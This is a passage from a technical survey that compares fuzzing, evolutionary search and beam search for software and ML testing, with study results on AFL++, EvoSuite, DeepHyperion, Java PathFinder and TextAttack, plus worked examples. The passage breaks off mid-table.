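They also ran all three on FuzzBench's 19 targets for six hours, ten times each. DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of them, but again its lead over AFL was small. On average, it reached 96.3% of the highest coverage seen on each target, compared with 95.5% for AFL and 83.6% for MOPT. MOPT came last on every target. AFL's clearest wins were on parsers for XML and PHP, where choosing different byte-level operators did little to produce well-formed files and AFL's greater speed mattered more.

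Speed also explains much of MOPT's poor result. AFL needed an average of 1,982 mutations to find each new piece of coverage, while MOPT needed 1,485 and DARWIN 1,491. So MOPT chose its operators about as well as DARWIN did, but DARWIN ran 48% more tests per second. MOPT's code may also have had a fault, since it only ever used 8 of the 15 operators.

DARWIN's advantage was larger in bugs than in coverage. Over ten 24-hour runs, it found 20 distinct bugs, while AFL found 12 and MOPT found 2. One of DARWIN's was a memory leak that had been in binutils for more than 24 years. These counts are small enough that luck can affect them a great deal. Adding DARWIN to another fuzzer, EcoFuzz, raised EcoFuzz's total from 1 bug to 26, but 17 of those came from a single run on one program.

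### How much of the gain came from havoc

*One Fuzzing Strategy to Rule Them All* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examined how much havoc contributes to the performance of more elaborate fuzzers. It compared havoc alone, starting from one input, with seven tools: AFL, AFL++, MOPT, FairFuzz, QSYM, Neuzz and MTFuzz. FairFuzz concentrates on rarely reached branches. QSYM solves the conditions that guard branches to find input values that pass them, and Neuzz and MTFuzz use neural networks to guide their mutations. Each of the eight fuzzers ran on 12 programs for 24 hours, five times.

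Havoc alone reached 31,126 edges on average, almost three times as many as AFL and about 50% more than the two neural fuzzers. Only MOPT and QSYM reached more, MOPT by less than 1%. QSYM reached 34,495, but it used three parallel threads, one of which ran havoc for the full 24 hours.

AFL did badly because, with its default settings at the time, it spent less than one of the 24 hours on havoc, its random mutation stage, while MOPT spent more than 16. This explains the apparent conflict with the DARWIN study, in which AFL beat MOPT. Jauernig and colleagues had turned off AFL's fixed series of changes, so it could spend nearly all its time on random mutation. Much of MOPT's earlier advantage seems to have come from spending longer in havoc rather than from choosing better operators within it.

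Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by having six of the fuzzers alternate between an hour of their own strategy and an hour of havoc. Under their original settings, the six had covered between 8,725 and 31,361 edges. With 12 hours of havoc each, they covered between 30,163 and 32,633, which reduced the gap between best and worst by 89%. QSYM still led, but when the others received two extra threads for havoc, AFL and MOPT slightly overtook it.

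Clever analysis did make a large difference on one program, `jhead`, which reads information stored in photographs. QSYM reached 4,516 edges on it, while every other fuzzer reached about 1,100. Solving for the required input values can get past a check like the one in version B, which random changes have almost no chance of passing.

The crash results agree with the coverage results. Havoc found 243 of the 256 crashes that Wu and colleagues counted as distinct. They counted a crash as distinct if it increased edge coverage, so one bug could count several times. `jhead` and one other program supplied 186 of the total. Havoc may also have received credit for crashes that depended partly on other strategies, because it mutates inputs they have saved.

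With Havoc alone, the fuzzer still kept every input that reached a new edge and built on it, so these results don't support blind random testing. The study suggests that a fuzzer with this rule and a fast supply of varied random mutations gets most of the benefit, and that extra techniques are worthwhile only if they improve results enough to justify the time they take.

Tuning havoc brought a modest further gain. Wu and colleagues found that the best number of operators to stack was 2, 8 or 32 in three different programs. They added a scheduler that learns, as it runs, how many to stack and whether to change single values or whole blocks of data. The scheduler raised average coverage by 11.1%, to 34,574 edges, which matched QSYM's result with a third of the threads. Coverage is only a stand-in for bugs, and a later section considers how well it predicts them.

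### Current practice

Developers have built several of these findings into their tools. By default, AFL++ uses a power schedule called "fast", derived from AFLFast, and leaves off the fixed series of changes because it is inefficient.

OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, runs LibFuzzer and AFL++, which replaced AFL in January 2021. By its own count, the service had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects by May 2025. No other method in this comparison has a public record of that size. The totals do not show how many of the bugs a random generator would have found with the same computing time.

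All this depends on fast executions. The run shown in AFL++'s sample status screen made 27.4 million executions in eight and a half hours, at about 890 a second. The minimum recommended in the documentation is 500 a second. A driving simulator that takes two seconds per test would need almost 21 months to run the same number of tests.

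## The case for evolving inputs toward a measured goal

Coverage-guided fuzzing records only whether each input reached new code. That is enough when the target runs a thousand times a second, but when a run takes minutes, the tester needs more information from each one. Search-based testing provides it by scoring every input on how close it came to a goal, such as reaching a particular branch of a program or causing a failure like a car leaving its lane. Researchers call this score fitness, and an evolutionary search uses it to choose parents.

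### Branch distance

Suppose a program crashes only if `x == 1000`, where x is a 32-bit integer. The program runs the same code for the inputs 990 and 7, so a coverage-guided fuzzer does not favor either one. Branch distance measures how far apart the two sides of the condition are. Here it is the absolute value of x − 1000, so 990 scores 10 and 7 scores 993. Lower is better, and zero means the condition is true.

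A search can use these scores to get closer to the target even without a population. For example, a simple rule adds 1 to x, doubles the step for as long as the distance to 1000 keeps falling, and returns to a step of 1 when it stops falling. Starting from 990, the search tries 991, 993 and 997, rejects 1005 because it is further away than 997, and then tries 998 and reaches 1000, for a total of six runs. Starting from 0, and trying subtraction whenever addition fails, the same rule needs 24 runs. Random generation would need 4.3 billion on average.

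Other conditions have distances of their own:

| Condition that should become true | Distance while it is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `x == 1000` | `abs(x − 1000)` | x = 990 scores 10 |
| `x < 1000` | `x − 1000 + 1` | x = 1003 scores 4 |
| `A and B` | distance of A plus distance of B | 10 and 4 score 14 |
| `A or B` | the smaller of the two | 10 and 4 score 4 |

A program has many branches, so a tool has to combine their distances. Fontes, Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation*, give each branch a score of 0 if the tests produced the desired outcome and 1 if no test reached the condition. If a test reached the condition without producing the outcome, the score is the distance d scaled to between 0 and 1, commonly with the formula d/(d + 1), which turns 10 into 0.91. Without scaling, a condition on file sizes would far outweigh a condition on people's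 ages. The sum of the branch scores can distinguish two sets of tests that both cover 75% of the branches, because one may be much closer to covering the rest.

Branch distance also changes the result for version B of the toy program, which compares all four bytes with `BUG!` at once. If the tester adds code to record the compared values, the distance can be the sum of the differences between the four pairs of bytes, which is 255 for the starting input of four zeros. A search that overwrites one random byte with a random value, and keeps the change only if the distance falls, can find the letters in any order and never loses one. The first letter takes 256 runs on average and the next three take 341, 512 and 1,024. The total is about 2,133, roughly half the 4,096 that coverage guidance needs at best for version A, where it must find the letters in order.

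This works only if the tool can measure how close an input came to satisfying the comparison. If the programmer had written `ok = (x == 1000)` and then `if ok`, a tool that looked only at the second line would compute a distance of 0 or 1, and 990 would score no better than 7. Some goals have the same problem. Almulla and Gay (2021), in *Learning How to Search*, give the example of making a program throw as many exceptions (errors that interrupt it) as possible. The count is easy to compute, but once a set of tests has triggered three exceptions, the count gives no guidance toward triggering a fourth.

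### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Now suppose the crash requires both `x == 1000` and `y == 50`, and the population has four members. The score is the sum of the two distances.

| Member | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 990 | 7 | 10 + 43 = 53 |
| Q | 1500 | 48 | 500 + 2 = 502 |
| R | 400 | 400 | 600 + 350 = 950 |
| S | 3 | 90 | 997 + 40 = 1,037 |

**Selection** chooses the parents. In a tournament, the algorithm draws a few members at random and takes the best. For example, if it draws P and S, then Q and R, it takes P from the first pair and Q from the second.

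**Crossover** swaps parts between parents. Swapping the y values of P and Q gives (990, 48), which scores 12, and (1500, 7), which scores 543. The first child is better than either parent because it combines one parent's good x with the other's good y.

**Mutation** makes a small random change. Adding 3 to the first child's x gives (993, 48), with a score of 9. Changing the second child's y to 20 gives (1500, 20), with a score of 530.

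**Replacement** forms the next population. The algorithm repeats these steps until it has four children, which replace P, Q, R and S. Many versions also keep the best old member unchanged so that it isn't lost by chance.

Fontes and colleagues use a population of 20 and tournaments of six in their tutorial, so the best member has a 30% chance of being in any one tournament, and the five worst can never win. Smaller tournaments give weak members more chances to pass on something useful. Larger ones concentrate the search on the current best members, which is faster if those members are near the goal but wastes effort if they can't be improved further.

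### How EvoSuite evolves tests for Java

EvoSuite, which Gordon Fraser and Andrea Arcuri created in 2010, applies this method to Java classes. Its inputs are short programs that create an object and call some of its methods with particular values, so the search must find a workable order of calls as well as the right numbers and strings.

*Whole Test Suite Generation* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2013) evolves a population of complete test suites and scores each suite on all the branches together. A branch that is impossible to reach adds the same constant to every suite's score, so it doesn't affect how the suites rank. A search that targets one uncovered branch at a time can spend its whole budget on such branches.

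*On the Effectiveness of Modular Testing in EvoSuite* (2026) explains that EvoSuite builds its first population of tests by inserting random statements from a pool of methods and constructors, using Java's type rules to avoid statements that make no sense. Mutation deletes a statement, inserts another from the same pool or modifies an existing one. Crossover makes two offspring from two parents.

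Scoring whole suites had a small drawback on larger classes. Rojas, Fraser and colleagues removed it by archiving each covered branch with the test that covered it, so that the search could concentrate on the branches still missing. EvoSuite later went further in the same direction. According to Olsthoorn, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2021), in *Hybrid Multi-level Crossover for Unit Test Case Generation*, its default algorithm by 2021 was DynaMOSA, which evolves individual tests and treats each branch as a separate objective. DynaMOSA uses the dependencies between branches to choose its current objectives, so it doesn't target an inner condition until a test has got past the outer one.

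Evolutionary search finds inputs, but testers still need an oracle to judge whether the program handled them correctly. One test in the tutorial by Fontes and colleagues tries to make a body-mass calculator classify a 91-year-old as a child. The program correctly throws an exception, so a tester who counted every exception as a bug would report a false alarm.

### Several goals at once

A tester may want high coverage, few tests and as many crashes as possible. Adding these into one score requires weights, and it is hard to say in advance how many extra tests one more percentage point of coverage is worth. Pareto dominance avoids the weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, and the tester can choose among them afterwards.

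NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, is the best-known way of evolving such a front. It merges parents and offspring, ranks them all, and keeps the better half. It ranks them first by non-dominated sorting, which puts every undominated candidate in front 1, sets those aside, puts whatever is now undominated in front 2, and so on. It then ranks candidates within each front, placing those with more space around them first.

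Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, used a version of this algorithm on a system that parks a car without a driver. The search varied the car's speed, the speed of a pedestrian crossing its path, and the moment the pedestrian set off. Its two objectives were, in simplified form, a small distance between car and pedestrian and a high car speed at the closest point. Here are four invented scenarios:

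| Scenario | Closest distance | Car's speed at that point | Dominated by | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 m | 0.5 m/s | none | 1 | infinite |
| B | 0.6 m | 1.0 m/s | none | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 m | 2.5 m/s | none | 1 | infinite |
| D | 1.0 m | 0.8 m/s | B | 2 | not needed |

B dominates D because its car comes closer to the pedestrian and is going faster. A's car comes closer than B's but is going slower, so neither dominates the other, and the same goes for B and C. A, B and C therefore form front 1.

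The crowding distance decides the order within that front. Deb and colleagues give the candidates at either end of an objective an infinite value, so A and C come first. For any other candidate, they take the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, divide it by the full range of that objective, and add up the results:

```
B:  (1.5 − 0.3) / (1.5 − 0.3)  +  (2.5 − 0.5) / (2.5 − 0.5)  =  1 + 1  =  2
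```

The final order is A and C, then B, then D. In a longer front, the gaps between candidates would differ, and those in a tight cluster would be discarded first.

If the population has room for two, NSGA-II keeps A and C. They give a good spread of trade-offs, but keeping C over B is an odd choice for a tester. The parking system's safety rule requires at least 0.8 metres of clearance while the car is moving, so A and B are failures and C is not. Sorokin and Kerscher changed the ranking to put failing scenarios ahead of passing ones before applying the two stages, which would save B. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati argue more generally that searching for a Pareto front misses failures.

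Adding objectives weakens the method, as Fontes and colleagues note. With two unrelated objectives, there is a 50% chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other. With nine, the chance is 2/2⁹, or about 0.4%, so almost all candidates land in front 1 and the first stage of the ranking stops distinguishing good candidates from bad. DynaMOSA needs a different scheme because it may have hundreds of branches as objectives.

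A second objective can supply guidance that the first one lacks. Fontes, Gay and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Interaction of Code Coverage and Non-Coverage Objectives in Search-Based Test Generation*, ran EvoSuite with branch coverage alone, with one of three other goals alone, and with coverage plus one of those goals. The three goals were to throw exceptions, produce varied outputs and make the program run for a long time. The combinations detected more faults than either kind of objective alone and did not reduce coverage, but they produced larger test suites, and the benefits were often smaller than earlier work had suggested. The exception count biases the search toward dangerous inputs, while branch distance helps it reach code where new exceptions might occur.

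### The best input of each kind

A population that evolves toward a single goal tends to fill up with relatives of its best member. If the best is a thick, upright handwritten 5 that a classifier nearly misreads, most of its descendants will be thick, upright 5s. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best input of each kind. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, by Mouret and Clune, which divides the possible inputs into a grid of features and stores one input per cell:

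```
map = empty grid, then add the starting inputs
repeat until the budget runs out:
    x = mutate(the input in a randomly chosen filled cell)
    run the target on x, and measure its score and features
    cell = the cell of the map that matches those features
    if cell is empty, or x has a better score than the input there:
        put x in cell
```

MAP-Elites chooses parents from all filled cells with equal chance, so an input that is far from causing a failure is as likely to be mutated as any other. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) applied it to a classifier of handwritten digits and to a neural network that steers a simulated car. For digits, the score is the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any other. The score falls toward zero as the classifier gets closer to a mistake and is negative once it makes one. A genetic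 algorithm whose best inputs score 0.1 would discard a thin, slanted 5 that scores 0.6. MAP-Elites keeps it until it finds a thin, slanted 5 with a lower score, and mutating it may expose a weakness that no upright digit would.

The tester has to choose the features. For the digits, three of the researchers looked at 630 images and chose boldness, breaks in the stroke, and rotation. They looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The number of light pixels, for example, had a correlation of 0.67 with boldness. They dropped a fourth feature, smoothness, because they agreed on only 66% of the images in a pilot and their best formula had a correlation of 0.05 with their ratings. For the car, four people rated 440 roads. The features for the car also included measures of how it drove, such as how much the steering angle varied.

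DeepHyperion mutates the curves that make up a digit, or the points that define a road, and rejects roads that cross themselves. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared it with two other generators, giving each an hour per run on digits and ten hours on driving. The averages for total failures were:

| Tool | Misread digits | Roads on which the car failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, depending on the features | 1,163 to 7,292 | 140 to 213 |
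| DLFuzz | 111 | not applicable |
| DeepJanus | 43 | 5 |

DeepHyperion's failures were also more spread out. On a map of the car's lane position and steering variation, it found failures in 53 cells on average, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. Counting cells favours DeepHyperion because it is designed to fill them. The totals in the table avoid that problem, but DeepJanus is designed to find pairs of similar inputs, one handled correctly and the other incorrectly, rather than to accumulate failures. The sixfold range for digits is also a reason for caution, since it comes entirely from the choice of features.

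The map can also help a developer find the cause of failures. DeepHyperion records what share of the inputs generated for each cell failed, and Zohdinasab and colleagues treat a combination of features as dangerous if that share is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%. As with any guided search, these shares don't measure how often users would encounter failures. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) later used the same search to test lane-keeping in two simulators, with maps that grouped similar failures to avoid reporting the same one repeatedly.

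### When crossover helps

Crossover is the only step of a genetic algorithm that neither coverage-guided fuzzing nor beam search depends on, so the case for a full genetic algorithm depends partly on whether crossover helps. It should help when parts of an input contribute to the score independently. In version B of the toy, with byte-by-byte distance, `BUzz` scores 140 and `zzG!` scores 93. Cutting both in the middle and swapping the ends produces `BUG!` in one step. A search with mutation alone would need to find two more correct characters, which would take about 1,500 runs.

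The same cross would work in version A, but it would almost never happen. The program stops at the first wrong letter, so `zzG!` scores no better than `zzzz` and selection doesn't favor it.

Crossover does harm when parts of an input have to agree. If the condition is `x == y`, then (5, 5) and (800, 800) both satisfy it, but the values in their children, (5, 800) and (800, 5), differ by 795. Such dependencies are common in real inputs. A file header may state the length of the data that follows, which will probably be wrong if crossover replaces that data with the second half of another file. In a Java test, a line may use a variable that an earlier line defined. Olsthoorn and colleagues explain that when EvoSuite cuts two tests at random points and joins the pieces, it has to replace the missing definitions with new random ones. The child compiles, but it may have lost the values that made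 its parent useful.

They also point out that this kind of crossover rearranges calls without combining the numbers and strings inside them. Their alternative, HMX, swaps statements as before, then finds calls to the same method in both tests and mixes their arguments. It joins the start of one string to the end of the other and replaces numbers with random values near those of the parents. On 103 Java classes, HMX significantly raised code coverage in about 30%, by up to 19%, and improved the detection of artificial faults in about 25%. Most of the classes were chosen because they had string or number arguments, where HMX had the best chance of helping. Random values near the parents' values are also close to what mutation would produce, so part of the gain may have come from changing the data more often.

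Removing crossover altogether is a more direct test. *EvoOtter* (2026), a tool that evolves tests to reproduce reported bugs, performed more than 10% worse on both of its benchmarks without crossover. However, a language model combines the parents in EvoOtter and can write a child that makes sense, so the result is weak evidence about crossover that cuts inputs at random points. A stricter test would cross each parent with a new random input. If the children were just as good, crossover would be acting only as a large mutation.

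DeepHyperion got its results with mutation alone, and the evidence on crossover from EvoSuite is mixed. These findings suggest that crossover is an option to test on each target, and that it is most likely to help when a tool can exchange complete, compatible parts.

### Evaluations and settings

A genetic algorithm has to run the target for every new member before it can choose the next parents. Fontes and colleagues ran one for 1,000 generations of 20 test suites each, or about 20,000 suite evaluations, to test a small class that calculates body mass index. The score, which was statement coverage minus a small penalty for long suites, rose from 63 to about 86 in the first 100 generations. The remaining 900 generations added less than 8 points, and the score didn't improve between generations 717 and 995.

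Searching with a simulator takes much longer. Sorokin and Kerscher allowed at least 1,000 evaluations per run and repeated each experiment ten times. At an optimistic one minute per simulation, 1,000 evaluations take about 17 hours, and ten runs take a week. Their search used a trained classifier to suggest regions where failures were likely, and it found an average of 93 distinct failures, compared with 28 for random generation. Simulations within a generation are independent, so 20 machines can run 20 at once, but the next generation can't begin until the slowest simulation finishes.

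Evolutionary search also has many settings. The tutorial's simple algorithm has ten: population size, tournament size, crossover probability, mutation probability, the number of generations, the number of generations without improvement before stopping, the maximum number of tests, the maximum number of actions per test, and two penalties for length. Trying three values of each would take 59,049 combinations, and because the search is random, comparing them would require more than one run of each. Testers mostly start from published defaults and adjust a few settings by hand, as Zohdinasab and colleagues did in preliminary runs.

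The choice of score is probably the most important one. Almulla and Gay tried to automate it by adding reinforcement learning to EvoSuite, so the tool could switch between scores during a run and keep those that had recently brought it closer to the real goal. This improved results by up to 107% when the goal was to find exceptions or make the tests more varied. It brought no significant improvement when the goal was to make artificial faults change the program's output. Almulla and Gay caution that the method can't help if none of the available scores is related to the goal.

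## The case for beam search over operator sequences

Beam search tries every operator on every input it has kept, so it never misses a promising next step by chance, as evolutionary search can when it chooses parents and mutations partly at random. This is practical when the tester has a short list of operators and suspects that two or three of them together will cause a failure. Someone testing an image classifier might have ten operators, such as a slight blur, a five-degree rotation and a fixed amount of darkening, and want to know which sequences of three change the label.

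### How the search works and what it costs

```
beam = the starting input
repeat d times:
    batch = every operator applied to every input in beam
    remove invalid inputs and duplicates from batch
    run the target on each input in batch, and save any failures
    beam = the b inputs in batch with the best scores
```

Each round adds one operator to each sequence. With a beam width of b = 1, this is greedy search, which takes the best single step every time and never goes back.

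With k operators, the first round needs k evaluations, because the beam holds only the starting input. Every later round applies k operators to b inputs:

```
evaluations = k + (d − 1) × b × k        for b no larger than k
```

Ten operators can form 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences of three. A beam search of width 3 needs 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 evaluations. With six operators per sequence, the number of sequences rises to a million, while the beam search needs 160 evaluations.

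The evaluations within a round can run in parallel, which helps when the target is slow. With 30 machines and a simulator that takes a minute per run, the 70 evaluations take three minutes. An evolutionary search that makes 1,000 evaluations in generations of 20 needs at least 50 minutes, however many machines it has, though it also tries far more inputs.

The results are also easy to interpret. A failure found in the second round needs only two operators, and knowing that a blur followed by a rotation changes the label gives a developer a good start on finding the cause.

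But the list of operators has to be short, so "blur" must be limited to one or two fixed strengths. For a 10-kilobyte file, flipping single bits already gives 80,000 possible changes, so a beam of width 3 needs 240,000 runs per round. A parser that does 10,000 runs a second finishes in 24 seconds, while a system that takes two seconds per run needs five and a half days. Fuzzers sample changes at random instead of trying them all.

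### When the needed operator ranks fifth

Suppose that only one of the 1,000 sequences makes the classifier fail: darken, then sharpen, then rotate. The score is the classifier's confidence in the right label, and lower is better. After the first round, the (invented) ranking is:

| Rank | Operator | Confidence in the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blur | 0.81 |
| 2 | add noise | 0.84 |
| 3 | rotate | 0.88 |
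| 4 | crop | 0.91 |
| 5 | darken | 0.93 |
| 6–10 | the rest | above 0.93 |

A beam of width 3 keeps the first three and drops "darken", so its remaining 60 evaluations can't find the failure. A beam of width 5 keeps "darken" and takes 10 + 50 + 50 = 110 evaluations, but it finds the failure only if "darken, sharpen" ranks among the best five of the 50 candidates in the second round. To guarantee finding the failure whatever the scores, the tester would have to keep every sequence. That takes 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 evaluations, more than running the 1,000 three-operator sequences directly.

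A tester who draws 110 three-operator sequences at random has only about a 10% chance of hitting the failing one. The beam of width 5 does better if the right steps survive both rounds more than about one time in ten. With a bad score, the beam can still do worse than random choice, because an operator that has no effect until another follows it will rank near the bottom every time.

If a narrow beam finds nothing, the tester can try again with a wider one. Running widths 1, 3 and 5 in turn takes at most 30 + 70 + 110 = 210 evaluations, and fewer if the tool stores the results of inputs it has already run. *TextAttack* stores results for all its search methods, which made one of its genetic algorithms five times as fast.

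### The toy program

In version A of the toy program, the score is the number of correct letters at the front. Each of the four bytes can change to 255 other values, so there are 1,020 one-byte changes per round. In the first round, only the change that writes `B` in the first position scores 1. Greedy search keeps it, finds `U` in the second round and `G` in the third, and causes the crash in the fourth.

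That takes at most 4 × 1,020 = 4,080 evaluations. If the search tries positions from left to right and values from low to high, it always reaches `!` after 798 evaluations of the last round, for a total of 3,858. The best coverage-guided fuzzer needs about as many on average (4,096), but one run in 20 takes more than about 7,900.

A wider beam only adds evaluations here. With width 3, the search fills the other two places in the beam with inputs that match fewer letters than the best one, and the maximum rises to 1,020 + 3 × 3,060 = 10,200 evaluations.

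In version B, all scores are tied until the crash, so the beam keeps an arbitrary input each round and will almost certainly find nothing. With the byte-by-byte distance as the score, greedy search again takes 3,858 evaluations, compared with about 2,133 on average for the random search described earlier. The random search accepts the first improvement it finds, while beam search evaluates the rest of the round's candidates before choosing the best.

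### Schedules in Java PathFinder

Researchers have used beam search in software testing since at least the early 2000s, when they applied it to programs that run several threads, or strands of execution, at once. Such a program may work or fail depending on which thread the computer runs next. A model checker controls these choices and explores them systematically. Each choice acts as an operator, and a failing sequence is a schedule that leads to an error. The number of schedules grows exponentially with their length, so a model checker often runs out of memory before it has tried them all.

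*Heuristic Model Checking for Java Programs* (Groce and Visser, 2002) added scored searches to Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java. One score favours schedules that switch threads as often as possible, because errors can occur in interleavings that ordinary testing rarely produces. The basic best-first search kept every unexplored state (a snapshot of the running program) in a queue and always explored the one with the best score. The user could also limit the queue's length, which made the tool discard the states with the worst scores.

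They tested the queue limit on the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which threads can deadlock, each waiting forever for another. With eight philosophers, the search without a limit ran out of memory after 487,942 states. With a limit of five states in the queue, the search discarded nearly all the others, which let it go deep enough to find the deadlock after 1,719 states. The limit of five still worked with 64 philosophers, while searches with limits of 40 and 160 ran out of memory with 32.

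*Heuristics for Model Checking Java Programs* (2004), their longer paper, includes beam search itself, which keeps the best states at each depth and cannot return to a shallower one. One test case was the Remote Agent, an AI system that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during experiments in May 1999. It deadlocked, and engineers had to restart it from Earth. These are some of the results on a Java version of the code, using the score that rewards switching threads:

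| Search | States explored | Time | Steps to the deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 5 | 35,514 | 14 s | 927 |
| Beam, width 40 | 238,945 | 91 s | 924 |
| Beam, width 160 | 1,025,595 | 386 s | 898 |
| Beam, width 1,000 | 1,604,940 | out of memory | none found |
| Best-first, queue of 5 | 38,449 | 15 s | 913 |
| Best-first, queue of 160 | 1,287,984 | 908 s | 869 |
| Depth-first with no score, at most 500 steps | 116,071 | 43 s | 500 |

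Widening the beam from 5 to 160 multiplied the number of states by 29 and shortened the schedule by 3%. The depth-first search in the last row used no score, yet it beat every beam except the narrowest and found a much shorter schedule.

A better score made more difference than the search rule. Best-first search found the deadlock in seven seconds and 158 steps when its score counted blocked threads. That score suits the problem because threads block one another in a deadlock.

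Groce and Visser saw the same thing in DEOS, a real-time operating system for small business aircraft, where testing had missed a subtle timing error. Best-first search that scored paths by the percentage of branches covered settled on paths that had covered many branches but led to no new ones, and it ran out of memory after about 20,000 states. With a score that favoured new branches, and then those taken least often, the search found the error after 2,701 states.

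With the thread-switching score, beam search was faster than best-first search at every width where both finished. Groce and Visser still judged best-first search better in general, partly because beam search needed a more careful choice of width. They also warned that a beam search that ends without finding an error doesn't show the program is correct.

### Word changes in text

For text, each single-word replacement is a separate operator, so longer texts have more operators. An example command in *TextAttack*'s documentation runs a beam search of width 4 against a film-review classifier and allows at most two changed words. Suppose a review has 20 words, each with eight acceptable synonyms. The first round has 20 × 8 = 160 candidates. Each word can change only once, so each of the four texts kept has 19 × 8 = 152 possible second changes, and the search makes 160 + 608 = 768 queries in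 total. Testing every two-word change would take 12,160 queries. For a 200-word review, the beam search needs 7,968 queries, which take more than four hours at two seconds each.

The computation beam search requires may explain why only one of the library's 16 ready-made attacks, HotFlip, uses it. Eight use a rule that requires less computation, which ranks the words by importance once and then changes them in that order. A later section compares these rules on the same texts.

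HotFlip saves queries differently, by using the model's gradient to estimate how much each possible change would increase the model's error. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, explain that one backward pass through the model gives all these estimates. The estimates assume that the error changes almost linearly and that the other words stay the same. Roth and colleagues think neither assumption is usually true, but say the search usually succeeds anyway.

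They also describe a hybrid, by Wallace, Stern and Song, that uses the gradient to shortlist changes and then runs the model on each one. With a shortlist of ten for each kept text, the width-4 search above would need 10 + 40 = 50 queries and five gradient calculations, whatever the length of the review. The tester needs access to the model's parameters, which rules out most commercial language models.

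### Whether the order of operators matters

Replacing two different words in a text gives the same result in either order. If order doesn't matter for any of the ten operators on a list, and each can be used once, there are 720 ordered sequences of three but only 120 different inputs. A search that doesn't remove duplicates may fill its beam with copies of one input.

The order of operators can matter a great deal for images. Suppose brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, one operator divides it by eight, and another multiplies it by eight. Darkening and then brightening turns a pixel of 100 into 12 and then 96, so the picture becomes slightly coarser. Brightening first gives 800, which the format cuts to 255, and darkening then gives 31. Every pixel that started at 32 or above ends up the same dark grey.

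For files, the question is open enough to need an experiment. AFL++ chooses each operator in a sequence without regard to the one before it, and so does MOPT, the scheduler described earlier. Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*, suspected that this wastes effort. They changed AFL++ so that it applied exactly two operators to each input, choosing evenly among its 32, and counted how many inputs with new coverage came from each of the 1,024 ordered pairs. They ran it 20 times on each of 13 programs and fitted this model to the counts for each program:

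```
N(i, j) = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij
```

N(i, j) is the number of useful inputs produced by operator i followed by operator j. The constant μ is a baseline, α_i is the effect of having i first, and β_j is the effect of having j second. The last term, γ_ij, is the interaction, which is what the pair adds or loses beyond those two effects. If γ were zero for every pair, a fuzzer could find the best pair by choosing each operator separately.

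Kitsios and colleagues excluded four programs because their data violated the model's assumption that observations are independent. For the other nine, they rejected the hypothesis of no interaction (p < 0.0001), but the size of the effect varied widely. Adding the interaction terms raised the share of variation that the model explained, adjusted for the extra terms, from 63% to 85% for a JSON parser, but the share stayed at 35% for the database SQLite.

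An interaction between operators is not the same as an effect of order, though. In nine of the 13 programs, a small change such as a bit flip worked best when a block change, such as deleting a stretch of bytes, came after it. After a block change, any operator did about equally well. The following invented counts would produce this pattern:

| First operator | Then a small change | Then a block change |
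|---|---|---|
| Small change | 1 | 3 |
| Block change | 3 | 3 |

If the effects added up, two block changes would score 5, so the effects interact. But a small change followed by a block change scores the same as the reverse, so order makes no difference. The experiment is good evidence that some operators work better together. Showing that their order matters would require comparing each pair with its reverse.

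Kitsios and colleagues then built MuoFuzz, a fuzzer that spends an hour collecting these counts and uses them for the rest of the run. After applying operator i, it picks the next operator j with probability proportional to N(i, j). In 30 runs of 24 hours per program, it had the highest or joint-highest median coverage on 10 of 13 programs. The differences from AFL++ were small, from 0.1% less to 4.4% more. They report significantly higher coverage than AFL++ on nine programs and than MOPT on eight, but they count p-values up to 0.1, and the usual threshold of 0.05 reduces those counts to eight and six. MuoFuzz typically took 15 hours to reach the coverage that AFL++ reached in 24.

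On a benchmark of known bugs, MuoFuzz found four bugs that AFL++ missed, while AFL++ found one that MuoFuzz did not. MuoFuzz found as many bugs in total as MOPT. The average number of bugs found per run did not differ significantly among the three.

MuoFuzz samples operator sequences and never rules out an operator that has worked at least once in a given position, so it is not a beam search. On 10 of the 13 programs, a variant that chose the first operator in proportion to its past success did no better than one that chose it at random. Kitsios and colleagues suggest that favoring past success reduced exploration, which is a milder form of beam search's problem with the operator that ranks fifth.

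Replacing the learned counts with random numbers reduced coverage below that of plain AFL++ on 11 programs, by 27% on one of them, so a fixed but wrong preference was worse than no preference. Learning from the previous two operators instead of one also reduced coverage on 12 programs, because most of the 32,768 possible triplets never produced a useful input during training. Beam search doesn't need learned counts, because it tests each longer sequence directly on the current input.

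### Nine tests of the score

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, applied beam search to neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network turns an image into symbols and a program reasons about them. In one task, the network reads the seven handwritten symbols of an arithmetic expression and the program calculates the answer, which a single misread digit can make wrong. The other tasks are solving Sudoku with pictures of digits, answering questions about coloured shapes, and finding the object that a command refers to. They tested four systems in nine combinations of system and task.

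Wen and colleagues' tool, NSAI-FUZZ, is a beam search despite its name. Its operators, such as replacing a handwritten 3 with another handwritten 3 or changing the brightness of a scene, are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Each run started from 20 inputs that the system had answered correctly and allowed 256 evaluations per input, with a beam width of 8. They repeated every run with ten random seeds. The search continued after finding a failure because the aim was to find as many as possible.

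The score combines five signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
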